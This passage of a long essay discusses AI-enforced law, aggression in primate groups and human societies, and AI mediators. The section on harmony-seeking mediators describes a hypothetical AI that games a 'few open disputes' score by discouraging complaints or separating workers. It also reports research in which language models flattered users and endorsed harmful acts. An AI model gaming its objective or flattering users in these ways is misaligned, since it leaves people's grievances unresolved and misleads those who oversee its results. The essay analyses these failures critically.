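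Some of the best evidence comes from events that changed policing for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. In 1994 a bomb destroyed a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, and the government put police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75 percent on the guarded blocks but hardly changed one or two blocks away. In Denmark, Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø (2021) studied a reform that added many more offenders to the police DNA database. Being in the database made offenders up to 42 percent less likely to reoffend within a year, though it did not change their sentences.

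Longer sentences do deter some crime. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, on condition that anyone who reoffended would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found that each extra month left on a former prisoner's old sentence reduced the chance of reoffending by roughly 1 percent.

Certain punishment does not always deter crime either. In a trial in Hawaii, people on probation spent a few days in jail soon after every failed drug test, and far fewer of them committed new crimes. A larger trial in four other states found no such benefit overall. An AI that caught every thief could probably prevent many thefts with mild penalties, but I doubt it would deter many people who are addicted or in a rage.

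### When a fine becomes a price

Mild penalties carry their own risk, because they can increase the behaviour they are meant to deter. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied Israeli day-care centres where a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. They counted late parents for four weeks, and then some of the centres charged a small fine for twelve weeks. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Centres that never introduced a fine saw no such rise.

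The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them pay for the extra time instead. Parents who were often late may also have been afraid, before the fine, of losing their child's place at the day-care centre, and a charge of ten shekels suggested that nothing worse would happen.

By Becker's reasoning, a fine can succeed even if parents treat it as a price. If it covers the teacher's time, the parents who still come late are those who gain more than the teacher loses. On this view, the mistake was setting the fine so low. But this reasoning works only for harms that money can compensate. If a village AI charged a small, automatic fee for each insult, people might insult each other more, and those insulted would not feel that the fee had bought anyone the right to do so. Alam and Rai's experiments with paid punishers suggest a further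 problem if whoever runs the system keeps the money.

### Crimes that do more good than harm

Becker subtracts offenders' gains from the harm they do, which seems perverse for murder. Harsanyi's filter would exclude the murderer's pleasure. But suppose Ruth is lost in a blizzard and saves her life by breaking into Tom's empty hut, causing $50 of damage. She would still break in if the penalty were $50, but she would freeze to death if an AI had made the door impossible to force.

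The example shows why stopping people is different from punishing them. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) uses the term "impossibility structures" for government rules that make a crime practically impossible for everyone, not just unwise. An ordinary penalty leaves the decision to the offender, who may know something the legislature did not. Rich's examples are a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital and a captain who enters a forbidden port in a storm. Courts can excuse both afterwards, but a car that cannot speed would prevent the driver from making that choice.

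Designers could build in exceptions, though Rich warns that people would abuse them. AI might help identify genuine exceptions. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, suggests that a system that learns from many cases could work out that a speeding car was on its way to a hospital. But it would have to do so correctly within seconds, and drivers would soon learn to fake emergencies by entering a hospital as their destination.

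Prevention also has advantages over punishment. It spares the victim, and the offender's children don't lose a parent to prison. Police and prosecutors, who may be prejudiced, no longer choose whom to pursue. Rich examines a device that would stop a car from starting if the driver had drunk too much. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, and police made over 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving the next year. In 2021, Congress told regulators to require such technology in new cars, but the regulators missed their 2024 deadline.

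According to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich accepts perfect prevention for strict-liability crimes, in which the offender's state of mind does not matter, but thinks it too great a threat to freedom for most others. Driving with too much alcohol in the blood is a good candidate because a sensor can measure the alcohol. Theft is harder to prevent. If Ruth takes Tom's cart, it is a crime only if she means to keep it and he hasn't lent it to her, so a machine would have to judge what she was thinking.

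### Punishing the innocent and watching everyone

A machine that watches everything will wrongly flag some innocent people because there are so many of them. Suppose an AI looks at a million acts, of which 1,000 are crimes. It detects 99 percent of the crimes and wrongly flags one innocent act in a thousand. It will flag 990 crimes and 999 innocent acts, so more than half of its accusations will be false. Stigler counted convictions of innocent people among the costs of enforcement, so a system that is cheap to run could still be costly overall if its false accusations led to convictions.

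Real systems can be much more accurate than that. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025, its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts, while helping officers make 962 arrests. Eight of the ten false alerts were for black people. But these cameras only check whether a face is on a list of wanted people, which is far easier than judging whether somebody is committing a crime.

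The result also depends on what officers do with an alert. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that at least eight Americans had been wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, and that 15 police departments had arrested people based on a match without other evidence linking them to the crime. The software made the false matches, but officers were at fault when they didn't check alibis. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* describes how speed cameras already shift the burden of proof by sending the ticket to the car's owner, who has to name the driver to get out of it. Shifting the burden this way seems tolerable for a parking fine but would be outrageous for a burglary charge.

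Loss of privacy is harder to put into Becker's formula. A device that limits a car's speed has to know the speed, and Rich expects pressure to add a location tracker and sell the data. *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain, 2008) reports that the FBI secretly ordered a carmaker to turn a car's built-in emergency microphone into a listening device. People who hear of such cases may resist even useful monitoring. Streetsblog argued in 2026 that a backlash against the surveillance company Flock was also discrediting traffic cameras and could lead to hundreds of deaths.

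Some technology might avoid this problem by revealing only the crime. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* describes tools that could alert the police to contraband in an unopened bedroom drawer. The article warns that current American search law would let the government detect every offence with such tools, because they expose no innocent activity. An innocent person would lose little privacy to a tool like that, provided it did nothing else. The stronger reason to fear it is that the government could use it to enforce bad laws as thoroughly as good ones.

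### Is some crime normal?

In 1895 the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that crime is a normal part of any healthy society. He asked readers to imagine a community of saints. It would have no murders or thefts, but its members would treat small faults with the horror others reserve for crimes. Durkheim reasoned that people will always differ, and that any group with strong shared feelings will condemn whoever departs most from those feelings.

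Durkheim also thought crime was useful. When people unite against an offender, they remind one another of what they believe, and their common rules grow stronger. A society that can stop every criminal can also stop people whose morality is ahead of its own. His example was Socrates, whom Athens condemned under its laws for a freedom of thought that later generations valued.

The first benefit comes from people's reaction to crime. It may explain why they crowd into courtrooms, but it does not justify letting a burglar into Tom's house, because Tom did not agree to lose his savings so that his neighbours could feel united. Serious crime is also unnecessary for this purpose, since the saints are scandalised by much less, and the long decline in European homicide suggests that ordinary people can be too. Durkheim called crime normal but did not think this was a reason to like it. He compared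 it to pain, a normal part of life that nobody enjoys, and he allowed that a society could have too much crime.

In a more modest version of the argument, Rich says that punishment teaches people an act is wrong, so if nobody can commit the act, nobody gets the lesson. This could matter if the machine broke down and people could commit the act again. But parents teach children that murder is wrong even where no murders have happened.

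### Laws that deserved to be broken

Durkheim's stronger argument is the one he illustrates with Socrates, that some crimes help to change a society's morals. In 1958 Mildred Jeter and Richard Loving, a woman of colour and a white man, left Virginia to marry in Washington, because Virginia made such marriages a crime. A few weeks after they came home, the sheriff walked into their bedroom at night and arrested them. A judge sentenced them to a year in prison, suspended on condition that they leave the state for 25 years. They appealed, and in 1967 the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's law and similar laws in 15 other states. Rich cites their case to argue that breaking an unjust law may be the best or only way to challenge it. If Virginia had been able to make their marriage impossible, they would have had no conviction to appeal against.

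Some laws, such as bans on interracial marriage, can be overturned without anyone breaking them. In 1947 Andrea Perez and Sylvester Davis applied for a marriage licence in Los Angeles, and the clerk refused because of their races. They sued, and in 1948 California's highest court struck down the state's ban. An AI that blocked illegal acts could leave this route open, as long as it told people what it had blocked and under which law, and a court would hear their challenge.

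People often don't know what a machine has prevented, and Rich worries that an option may vanish without anyone thinking to complain. Calo (2010), in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, uses Prohibition to show what would be lost. American law banned the sale of alcohol from 1920, but so many people went on drinking that a government commission concluded in 1931 that they could not all be stopped. Repeal came two years later. Soon afterwards, a doctor at a chemical plant noticed that workers exposed to the compound disulfiram felt ill when they drank. Calo asks whether the government would have put it in the water supply if the discovery had come earlier. He thinks it probably would not have, because nobody enforced laws that way then. If it had, the drinking would have stopped, and politicians might have concluded that the law was a success.

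Custers compares lawbreaking to genetic mutation. Most mutations do harm, but a species without mutations cannot adapt. Similarly, if a legal system allows no deviation, people may never find out that a rule has become unfair. He points to blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed. He does not claim that anyone has a right to break the law.

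The comparison works best for crimes with no unwilling victim. Drinkers and interracial couples showed the public that what they did was mostly harmless or at least worth tolerating, but the public learns nothing new about burglary from another burglary. An AI could also preserve some of the information without the crimes, by publishing how often people try to do what it prevents or by letting one district try a looser rule. Counts of attempts would have been less persuasive than the Lovings, though, because a count cannot show anyone what a marriage is like.

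A simpler reply is that people who dislike a law should change the law and leave its enforcement alone. Rich attributes a view like this to Mulligan, who warns in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (2008) against confusing objections to a law with objections to the technology that enforces it. Rich thinks the two should be considered together, partly because citizens may accept a sweeping law only if they expect the police not to enforce it every time. A speed limit of 30 that everyone understands to mean 35 becomes a different law when cars cannot exceed 30. Raising the limit to 35 is a sensible remedy, which supports Mulligan, but someone would have to make similar changes to thousands of laws before automatic enforcement begins. Thomas (2024) goes further than either and suggests that the state has some duty not to enforce the law fully, even when the law is just and the state can afford to,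 though other duties can outweigh this one.

Zittrain adds two dangers that good legislation would not remove. The first is that machines apply rules crudely. An American-funded service that helped Iranians get around their government's censors also tried to block pornography, and its filter for the word "ass" blocked usembassy.state.gov. The second is that governments can copy one another's tools, so a dictator can delete dissent with a system that a democracy built to delete libels.

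Until now, rulers have needed some help from the people they rule. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson model a society in which the police depend partly on people reporting each other, and lawbreakers keep quiet for fear of attracting attention. Suppose most villagers graze about ten sheep on the common and a few graze twenty. If the village sets a limit of twelve, most people obey it and can report the rest. If it sets a limit of four, nearly everyone breaks the law and nobody reports anybody, so the man with twenty sheep has little reason not to bring thirty. Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that strict laws that clash with people's habits can backfire, and that governments do better to tighten laws gradually.

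If an AI watched the common through cameras, the village wouldn't need informers and could immediately enforce the limit of four sheep per villager. That would help a great deal if the grass can feed only that many. If it can feed ten per villager, people will go hungry under a law they could once have defeated by not reporting each other.

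## What happened when aggression was reduced in real groups?

An AI that could enforce a grazing limit could also try to enforce peace. Nobody has used an AI this way, but researchers have recorded what happened in groups that lost their most aggressive members, or the members who kept order. Two of the best records are of monkeys, and at first their results seem contradictory.

### A troop that lost its most aggressive males

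In the early 1980s, a troop of olive baboons called Forest Troop slept near a tourist lodge with an open rubbish pit in Kenya's Masai Mara. Another troop lived off the pit, so outsiders had to compete with it for food. Seven Forest Troop males went there every morning. They were more aggressive than the eight who stayed away, but no higher in rank. In 1983 infected meat in the pit started an outbreak of tuberculosis. By 1986 it had killed all the Forest Troop males who ate there, who made up 46 percent of the troop's adult males, but no other members of the troop.

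The survivors were calmer, as expected. But male baboons move to other troops at puberty, and by 1993 every adult male in Forest Troop had arrived since the outbreak. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) compares ten Forest Troop males from 1993–96 with 19 from the same troop before the outbreak and 31 from a troop about 50 kilometres away.

The new males had taken on the troop's calmer ways. They attacked females less than males in the comparison groups did, and they spent more time grooming with females than males in the distant troop did. In the comparison groups, about 80 percent of contests over rank were between males more than two ranks apart, which usually means a strong male is harassing a weak one. That share was much lower in Forest Troop, and its low-ranking males lacked the raised stress hormone levels that such males had before the outbreak.

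The males of 1993–96 were involved in aggression about as often as those in the comparison groups, although the primatologist Frans de Waal, in a commentary published with the study, described a lasting drop in aggression. Their targets had changed. They attacked males close to their own rank more often, and females and the weakest males less often.

Nobody knows exactly how the newcomers learned this. Sapolsky and Share followed five of them. At first these males attacked females as often as newcomers elsewhere did, so the troop had probably not just attracted gentle males. The resident males treated them no better than usual, but females groomed them sooner and sat closer to them. Perhaps females who were attacked less were friendlier, and their friendliness calmed the newcomers. The troop had about twice as many females as males, but that probably doesn't explain the newcomers' change,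 because other troops with similar ratios behaved like ordinary baboons.

This evidence comes from one troop and one accident. Sapolsky and Share warn that a male could exploit the others' restraint and destroy the pattern, much as a lone hawk does well among doves.

### A group that lost its peacekeepers

*Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* (Flack, Krakauer and de Waal, 2005) describes a study of 84 pigtailed macaques in an outdoor compound in Georgia, United States. Three powerful males and the top-ranking female made most of the successful interventions in fights. They averaged about 35 each, compared with about six for each of the other adults and near-adults. The four often took neither side, and sometimes they stopped a fight just by approaching.

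On randomly chosen days, about once every two weeks, the researchers shut the three males indoors for ten hours. They left the female in place because removing her might have upset the ranking among females. They then compared 78 hours when the males were absent to 156 hours when everyone was present.

The group had about seven fights an hour with or without the males. But without them, the remaining monkeys were more aggressive on average, bit more, and more often joined in each other's attacks. Friendly contact followed 17 percent of fights, down from 25 percent.

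The males' absence also affected monkeys who weren't fighting. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) used the same experiment to count each animal's social partners. After accounting for the loss of the males as partners, they found that the remaining monkeys groomed and played with fewer individuals and sat near a more closed circle of companions.

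Low-ranking monkeys started fewer attacks on those above them while the males were absent, which is evidence against the idea that the monkeys were competing for the males' places. The permanent removal of a sick, low-ranking female did not have effects similar to those of the males' absence. But the experiment involved only one captive group, whose members could not move away from each other, and each absence lasted less than a day. Over several months, other monkeys might have taken over the peacekeeping, or the group might have settled into a different way of life.

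### Starting fights and stopping them

What the missing males had been doing helps reconcile the two studies. Tuberculosis killed baboons who were unusually ready to fight, while Flack's team removed macaques who ended other animals' fights. Both kinds of male use force or the threat of it. Suppose Peter starts four fights a month at an inn, and Ada ends four by shoving people apart. An AI that counted shoves might rate them as equally aggressive, even though calming Peter would prevent four fights and calming Ada would let four continue.

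Later work on rhesus macaques, a more quarrelsome species, supports this distinction. For *Network Stability Is a Balancing Act of Personality, Power, and Conflict Dynamics* (2011), McCowan, Beisner and colleagues watched seven captive groups of 108 to 197 animals for about 1,400 hours. Groups whose members were better at stopping fights had fewer serious wounds, but the rate of hitting and biting did not predict wounding. Calm, powerful males were the best at stopping fights, while excitable animals rarely tried, even though others often submitted to them.

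How animals intervened in fights also mattered. *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* (Beisner and McCowan, 2013) found fewer wounds in groups where animals more often stopped larger fights without taking sides. It found more wounds in groups where animals more often successfully backed a relative who was already winning the contest for rank. The study covered only seven groups, so some of these patterns could be due to chance. Fights may also be easier to stop in a peaceful group.

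Rank alone may not identify the animals that hold a group together. *Matrilineal Behavioral and Physiological Changes following the Removal of a Non-Alpha Matriarch* (Wooddell, Kaburu and colleagues, 2016) reports that aggression rose within a sick female's family after vets removed her from another captive rhesus troop. She was the troop's oldest female but not one of its three highest-ranking. This was a single removal, and her relatives may have been fighting over rank because they had lost her support.

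A group can also become more peaceful without losing any members. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* (de Waal, 2004) describes an experiment in which young rhesus monkeys lived for five months with stumptail macaques, who readily make up after fights. Even after the researchers separated the two species, the rhesus monkeys made up about three times as often as is normal for them.

### Europe's long decline in killing

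People in some places have also become much less violent, over periods far longer than any primate study has covered. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected hundreds of local estimates of homicide in Europe. They suggest that about 30 or 40 people in every 100,000 died by homicide each year in the late Middle Ages, compared with one or two in the twentieth century. The decline began earlier in England and the Low Countries than in Italy. Much of the decline came from men fighting each other less.

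Medieval homicide rates are rough because historians often don't know how many people lived in a town. Four killings in a year is a rate of 80 per 100,000 if the town had 5,000 people and 40 if it had 10,000. Better medicine now saves people who would once have died of their wounds, but most of the decline came before surgeons could do much for them. The size of the decline is uncertain, though few historians doubt that it was large.

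The sociologist Norbert Elias offered the best-known explanation in *The Civilizing Process* (1939), before anyone had assembled these figures. He argued that as kings gradually took control of armed force, nobles who had once won land by fighting had to win favour at court, where outbursts of temper reduced their influence. Trade and government also made people depend on more strangers, which rewarded self-control. Habits that began at court then spread to everyone else.

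Critics reply that medieval people were less impulsive than Elias supposed. Feuds had rules, and families often negotiated payments after a killing, much as the Mentawai do. The historian Stuart Carroll has shown that French nobles in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries could have polished manners and still pursue bloody feuds. Eisner points out that killings stayed common in some Italian states that had plenty of officials and police. He and others suspect that people must also trust the courts before they will give up revenge. That seems right to me, since Ruth has little reason to leave Tom alone if she expects the court to favour him.

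When courts replaced revenge in medieval England, the Crown took a convicted killer's goods, and the victim's family lost the compensation that older law had given them. English courts also probably hanged tens of thousands of people in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, many of them for theft. States that kept peace at home also fought enormous wars abroad, and homicide figures don't include those deaths.

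### Who paid for colonial peace?

Colonial governments often ended feuds and raids much faster, but the people they pacified suffered for it. In 1874 American troops attacked a camp of Kiowa, Comanche and Cheyenne at Palo Duro Canyon in Texas, burned their supplies and shot about a thousand of their horses. The army later imprisoned some of the leaders in Florida without trial. Kiowa raiding ended, and the government eventually opened most of their reservation to settlers. In Sudan in the late 1920s, British aircraft bombed Nuer herds and villages before officials brought feuds under the authority of government courts.

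Among the Waorani of Ecuador, killings fell steeply after missionaries made peaceful contact in 1958. The anthropologists Clayton and Carole Robarchek argued that many Waorani were already tired of revenge but could not safely stop while their enemies carried on. Missionaries and Waorani women with relatives on both sides carried assurances between the groups. This took far less force than the American campaign, but it still brought harm. Polio struck the crowded mission settlement in 1969, and oil companies moved onto land that the Waorani had once defended from outsiders with spears.

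### Guns and peacemaking among the Enga

The Enga of Papua New Guinea had their own peacemaking institutions before colonial rule. University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) describes how, from about 1850, they paid enemies in pigs and other valuables to end wars. They also built a network of ceremonial exchange that grew to include 60,000 people, who needed peace to trade. Australian officials with armed men kept order from the 1950s, while Enga traditions weakened. Fighting returned a few years before independence in 1975, as inequality grew. The last great exchange took place a few years after independence.

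At first the wars were fairly contained. The Enga fought with bows and arrows and kept guns out of warfare to avoid heavy losses. Then in 1990 some young men began using shotguns and semi-automatic rifles. Ambushes replaced open battles, and clans hired gunmen they called "Rambos". When elders tried to make peace, armed youths told them to go away.

Wiessner and Pupu studied 501 of these recent wars and 129 customary court sessions in *Toward peace*. Between 1991 and 2010, the fighting killed 4,816 people out of a population of 400,000 to 500,000. That is about 50 deaths per 100,000 a year, more than Eisner's average for late medieval Europe. People burned schools and missions, and thousands fled their homes.

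| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

The Enga first reduced the killing by ending wars sooner. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, but the share that ended with five deaths or fewer rose from 23 percent in 1991–95 to 74 percent in 2006–10. By 2010 and 2011, Enga province had few wars.

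The village courts, which mostly order compensation, gave clans a way to settle without looking weak. But the courts cannot be the whole explanation, because they existed before the guns arrived and did not prevent the fighting that followed. The government had set them up in the 1970s and added a branch for tribal wars in 1982, eight years before the guns. Wiessner thinks the courts succeeded later because people were exhausted and wanted to stop, and because Christianity gave them a shared language for peace. *Collective Action for War and for Peace* (Wiessner 2019) adds that peacemakers appeal to emotion and ritual as well as practical interest, so an AI that calculated fair compensation in pigs would have done only part of what peacemaking requires.

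Wiessner and Pupu warned that disputes over natural resources, or large numbers of discontented young men, could start another round of war. The peace did not last. A battle in Enga in February 2024 killed dozens of people. PINA's *More than 60 bodies recovered from PNG* (2024) gave an early count, though other counts were lower. O'Regan's *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?* (2026) notes that fighting delayed aid after a landslide that May. In September, the government authorised lethal force near the province's Porgera gold mine, according to PINA's *PNG authorises lethal force to quell deadly violence near Porgera mine* (2024). Jimal's *ENGA PPC SAYS THE LAW WILL TAKE ITS COURSE FOLLOWING KILLINGS* (2026) reported that after more killings in June 2026, communities in Laiagam were again urged to leave the matter to the law.

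### How much of this would apply to an AI?

None of these cases tested the effect of deliberately making people calmer. The baboons come closest, but their aggression fell after disease killed nearly half the adult males, and an AI that served human interests would not use that method. In Europe, people may have become more self-controlled, but they also gained courts and police, and nobody can fully separate the effects of the two. The evidence is better for changing how people settle disputes than for changing their tempers.

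The macaque experiment is the clearest warning. If an AI made everyone in the village less willing to confront others, Ada might stop breaking up fights before Peter stopped starting them. The experiment suggests that the effects could appear within hours, at least in a confined group. We can't learn from it what would happen if something replaced the peacekeepers, and an AI might separate fighters more reliably than Ada does, without favouring her relatives.

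But the villagers could come to depend on it. Australian officers kept the peace among the Enga for about two decades, and by the time fighting returned, some customs that had once restrained it had weakened. Inequality and guns contributed heavily to the later wars, so dependence on outsiders explains at most part of them. An AI that settled every quarrel might leave Ruth and Tom with even less practice at settling their own, and the company that ran it could raise its price or shut it down.

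An AI that enforced peace could also be harder to remove than a colonial government, which needed soldiers and local helpers and eventually left. The Kiowa lost their land to the power that stopped their raids. People who disarmed under such an AI would need some assurance that whoever controlled it could not do the same to them.

The Waorani case suggests a more limited job for an AI. If two families want to end a feud but neither trusts the other to stop, the AI could carry messages between them or check that both have handed in their guns. The village could also use Flack's method and switch the AI off for a day now and then, to find out whether anyone else still breaks up fights.

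## What would an AI aiming at harmony do?

Suppose Ruth and Tom give up farming and take jobs at a cheese factory, where Tom becomes her supervisor. He keeps giving her the night shifts and presents her ideas to the managers as his own. The developers of the factory's AI mediator reward it for having few open disputes at the end of the year. This harmony objective rewards the AI for seeing little conflict, so the AI could score well without improving anyone's working life.

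### Three ways to close a dispute

In an ordinary year, 100 grievances arise at the factory. Workers report 60 of them and keep quiet about the other 40. The mediator settles 40 of the reported ones, which leaves 20 open in December. The developers would like only 10 to be open.

The AI could settle ten more disputes. For example, it might find from the rota that Ruth has worked twice as many nights as anyone else, and get Tom to share them out. It could also discourage complaints by making the form longer or by reminding Ruth that a complaint might damage her relationship with her supervisor. Or it could separate people by moving one member of a quarrelling pair to another building and closing the case.

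| | Ordinary year | Settles more | Discourages complaints | Separates people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievances workers report | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Disputes open in December | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Grievances nobody has settled | 60 | 50 | 80 | 60 |

The AI gets the same score with each method, but discouraging complaints leaves 30 more grievances unsettled than settling disputes does. Separating people leaves as many unsettled as before. If six of the ten separated pairs would have made up within a month, twelve people have also lost a colleague unnecessarily.

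Discouraging complaints also helps Tom. He has no reason to complain about a rota that suits him, so a mediator that makes complaining harder takes his side without hearing the case. Separating people can likewise favour the senior person if the junior one is always the one who moves.

An AI could end up discouraging complaints without anyone planning it. Suppose it tries several versions of a complaints page and keeps whichever one leaves the fewest disputes open. Settling a quarrel may take hours of conversation, while one off-putting sentence affects everybody who reads the page, so trial and error will tend to favor adding the sentence over settling quarrels.

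People make similar mistakes with counts of reported problems. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected better-led teams of hospital nurses to make fewer drug errors. Those teams reported more errors, apparently because the nurses were less afraid to admit them. A rise in complaints at the factory could mean that workers have begun to trust the mediator. The developers would learn more from an anonymous survey that included people who had never complained, provided someone other than the AI ran it.

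### Agreeing with whoever is in the room

A developer might instead reward an AI for leaving its users satisfied. Ruth then describes her quarrel to a chatbot that has no contact with Tom. The only conflict it can observe is its own with Ruth, which it can avoid by telling her she is right. Researchers call this habit of flattering and agreeing with users sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. They also endorsed 47 percent of a separate set of harmful acts, including lying and forging a signature.

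The study used only posts that the forum had condemned, which makes the gap as wide as possible because any honest disagreement with the forum counts as flattery. Still, honest disagreement is unlikely to account for half the answers. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current ones may behave differently.

Three experiments then tested how flattery affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. Some talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and others to a version that disapproved. People who talked to the flattering version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, a drop of 10 percent. With imagined quarrels, the drops were 28 and 21 percent. In letters to the other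 person, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

Participants rated the flattering version's answers 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Many called it objective or fair. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI rather than a person trusted it less, but it affected their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

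The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the disapproving AI made people more willing to apologise. The experiments also mostly measured what people intended to do after a single conversation.

Being more willing to apologise is not always better, either. Cheng and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint that they deliberately sought ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, so nobody knows how many of those participants owed an apology. An AI that scored itself on apologies might tell Ruth to say sorry to Tom for mentioning the night shifts. A better adviser would ask her what Tom would say if he were there. The flattering replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the harm they caused.

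### A statement everyone can sign

An AI that hears from everyone has less reason to flatter one of them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator of this kind and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in five steps:

1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
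2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with those rankings.
4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The system repeats the drafting and voting with the criticisms included.

To compare the AI with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The others preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

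The procedure also brought people's views closer together. A group in which 80 percent agree with a proposal and 20 percent disagree has an agreement score of 60 points. This score rose by about 8 points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Groups seemed to converge in the same way when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from the AI.

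The statements represented minorities fairly well. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and their views had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements, which rose to 36 percent after the criticisms. People's own opinions moved more often toward the majority, which grew in about 30 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their minds. In a further trial with a representative sample of 200 people in Britain, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and opinion on Brexit did not change.

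Still, a system that looks for the statement people will most readily endorse can end up with one that decides nothing. Suppose five workers at the cheese factory discuss night shifts:

- Ruth and Ada want everyone to take an equal share. Their second choice is "The factory should treat everyone fairly", and their last is to let supervisors decide.
- Tom and Peter want supervisors to decide. The sentence about fairness is their second choice too, and equal shares are their last.
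- A fifth worker likes the sentence about fairness best.

The sentence about fairness beats each of the other proposals by three votes to two. Everyone can accept it, although Ruth still works nights.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this danger in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. They warn that the statements, though informative in small groups, could become short and bland if they had to win endorsement from a very large one. They also warn that people could exaggerate or misstate their views to pull the result their way. They suggest, among other things, that a statement can set out both what the group agrees on and what it still disagrees about. At the factory, a statement such as "We all want a fair rota, but we are split on whether supervisors should set it" might show the workers what they have to vote on.

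An AI summarizing a large group may also underrepresent the minority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) looked at AI summaries of 1,000 opinions at a time. On a question about tariffs, the summaries represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else. The paper attributes this to how few such opinions there were, which makes them easy for a model to overlook. If Ruth's opinion were overlooked, she might have no way of knowing.

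Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself never thought discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that people often prefer being validated and avoiding conflict, so user satisfaction alone isn't enough to judge a mediator.

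Other designs show more of the disagreement or leave more of the work to people. Polis, an online platform, lets people vote on one another's statements, then shows which groups of voters think alike and where they differ. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool for learning to find consensus by practising with AI characters who draw on real people's voices. *Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying takes more time than most people have. That could bring in workers who would never attend a meeting, but Ruth would get less practice at arguing with Tom.

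A practical test for any of these systems is whether Ruth, after using it, could say what Tom still objects to. If she could, the system has helped them disagree. If they both think they agree but have different rotas in mind, it has hidden the disagreement until the next rota goes up.

### Moving hostile posts down the page

Social media companies already decide how much hostility people see, because their software chooses the order of posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that changed this order for 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across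 party lines, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four.

After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the researchers' browser extension spent a week moving these posts far down some people's feeds and adding more of them to other people's. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth toward the other party, people who saw fewer ended up about 2.1 degrees above a comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees below. Those who saw fewer also reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling, though the effect on their emotions had gone by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

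Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that they had removed nothing, because removing posts might raise concerns about censorship. Anyone who kept scrolling could still find the hostile posts. Ordinary disagreement was also unaffected, since a post that only attacked a tax plan would not meet the threshold of four attitudes. But refusing to compromise with the other party is a respectable political position, and a lower threshold could push posts that express it down the feed. If a platform permanently ranked hostile posts lower without telling anyone, its users might believe that their opponents had calmed down.

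In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from a politically varied list of sources. Their stated aim, drawn partly from agonism, is to make conflict constructive without eliminating it or enforcing consensus.

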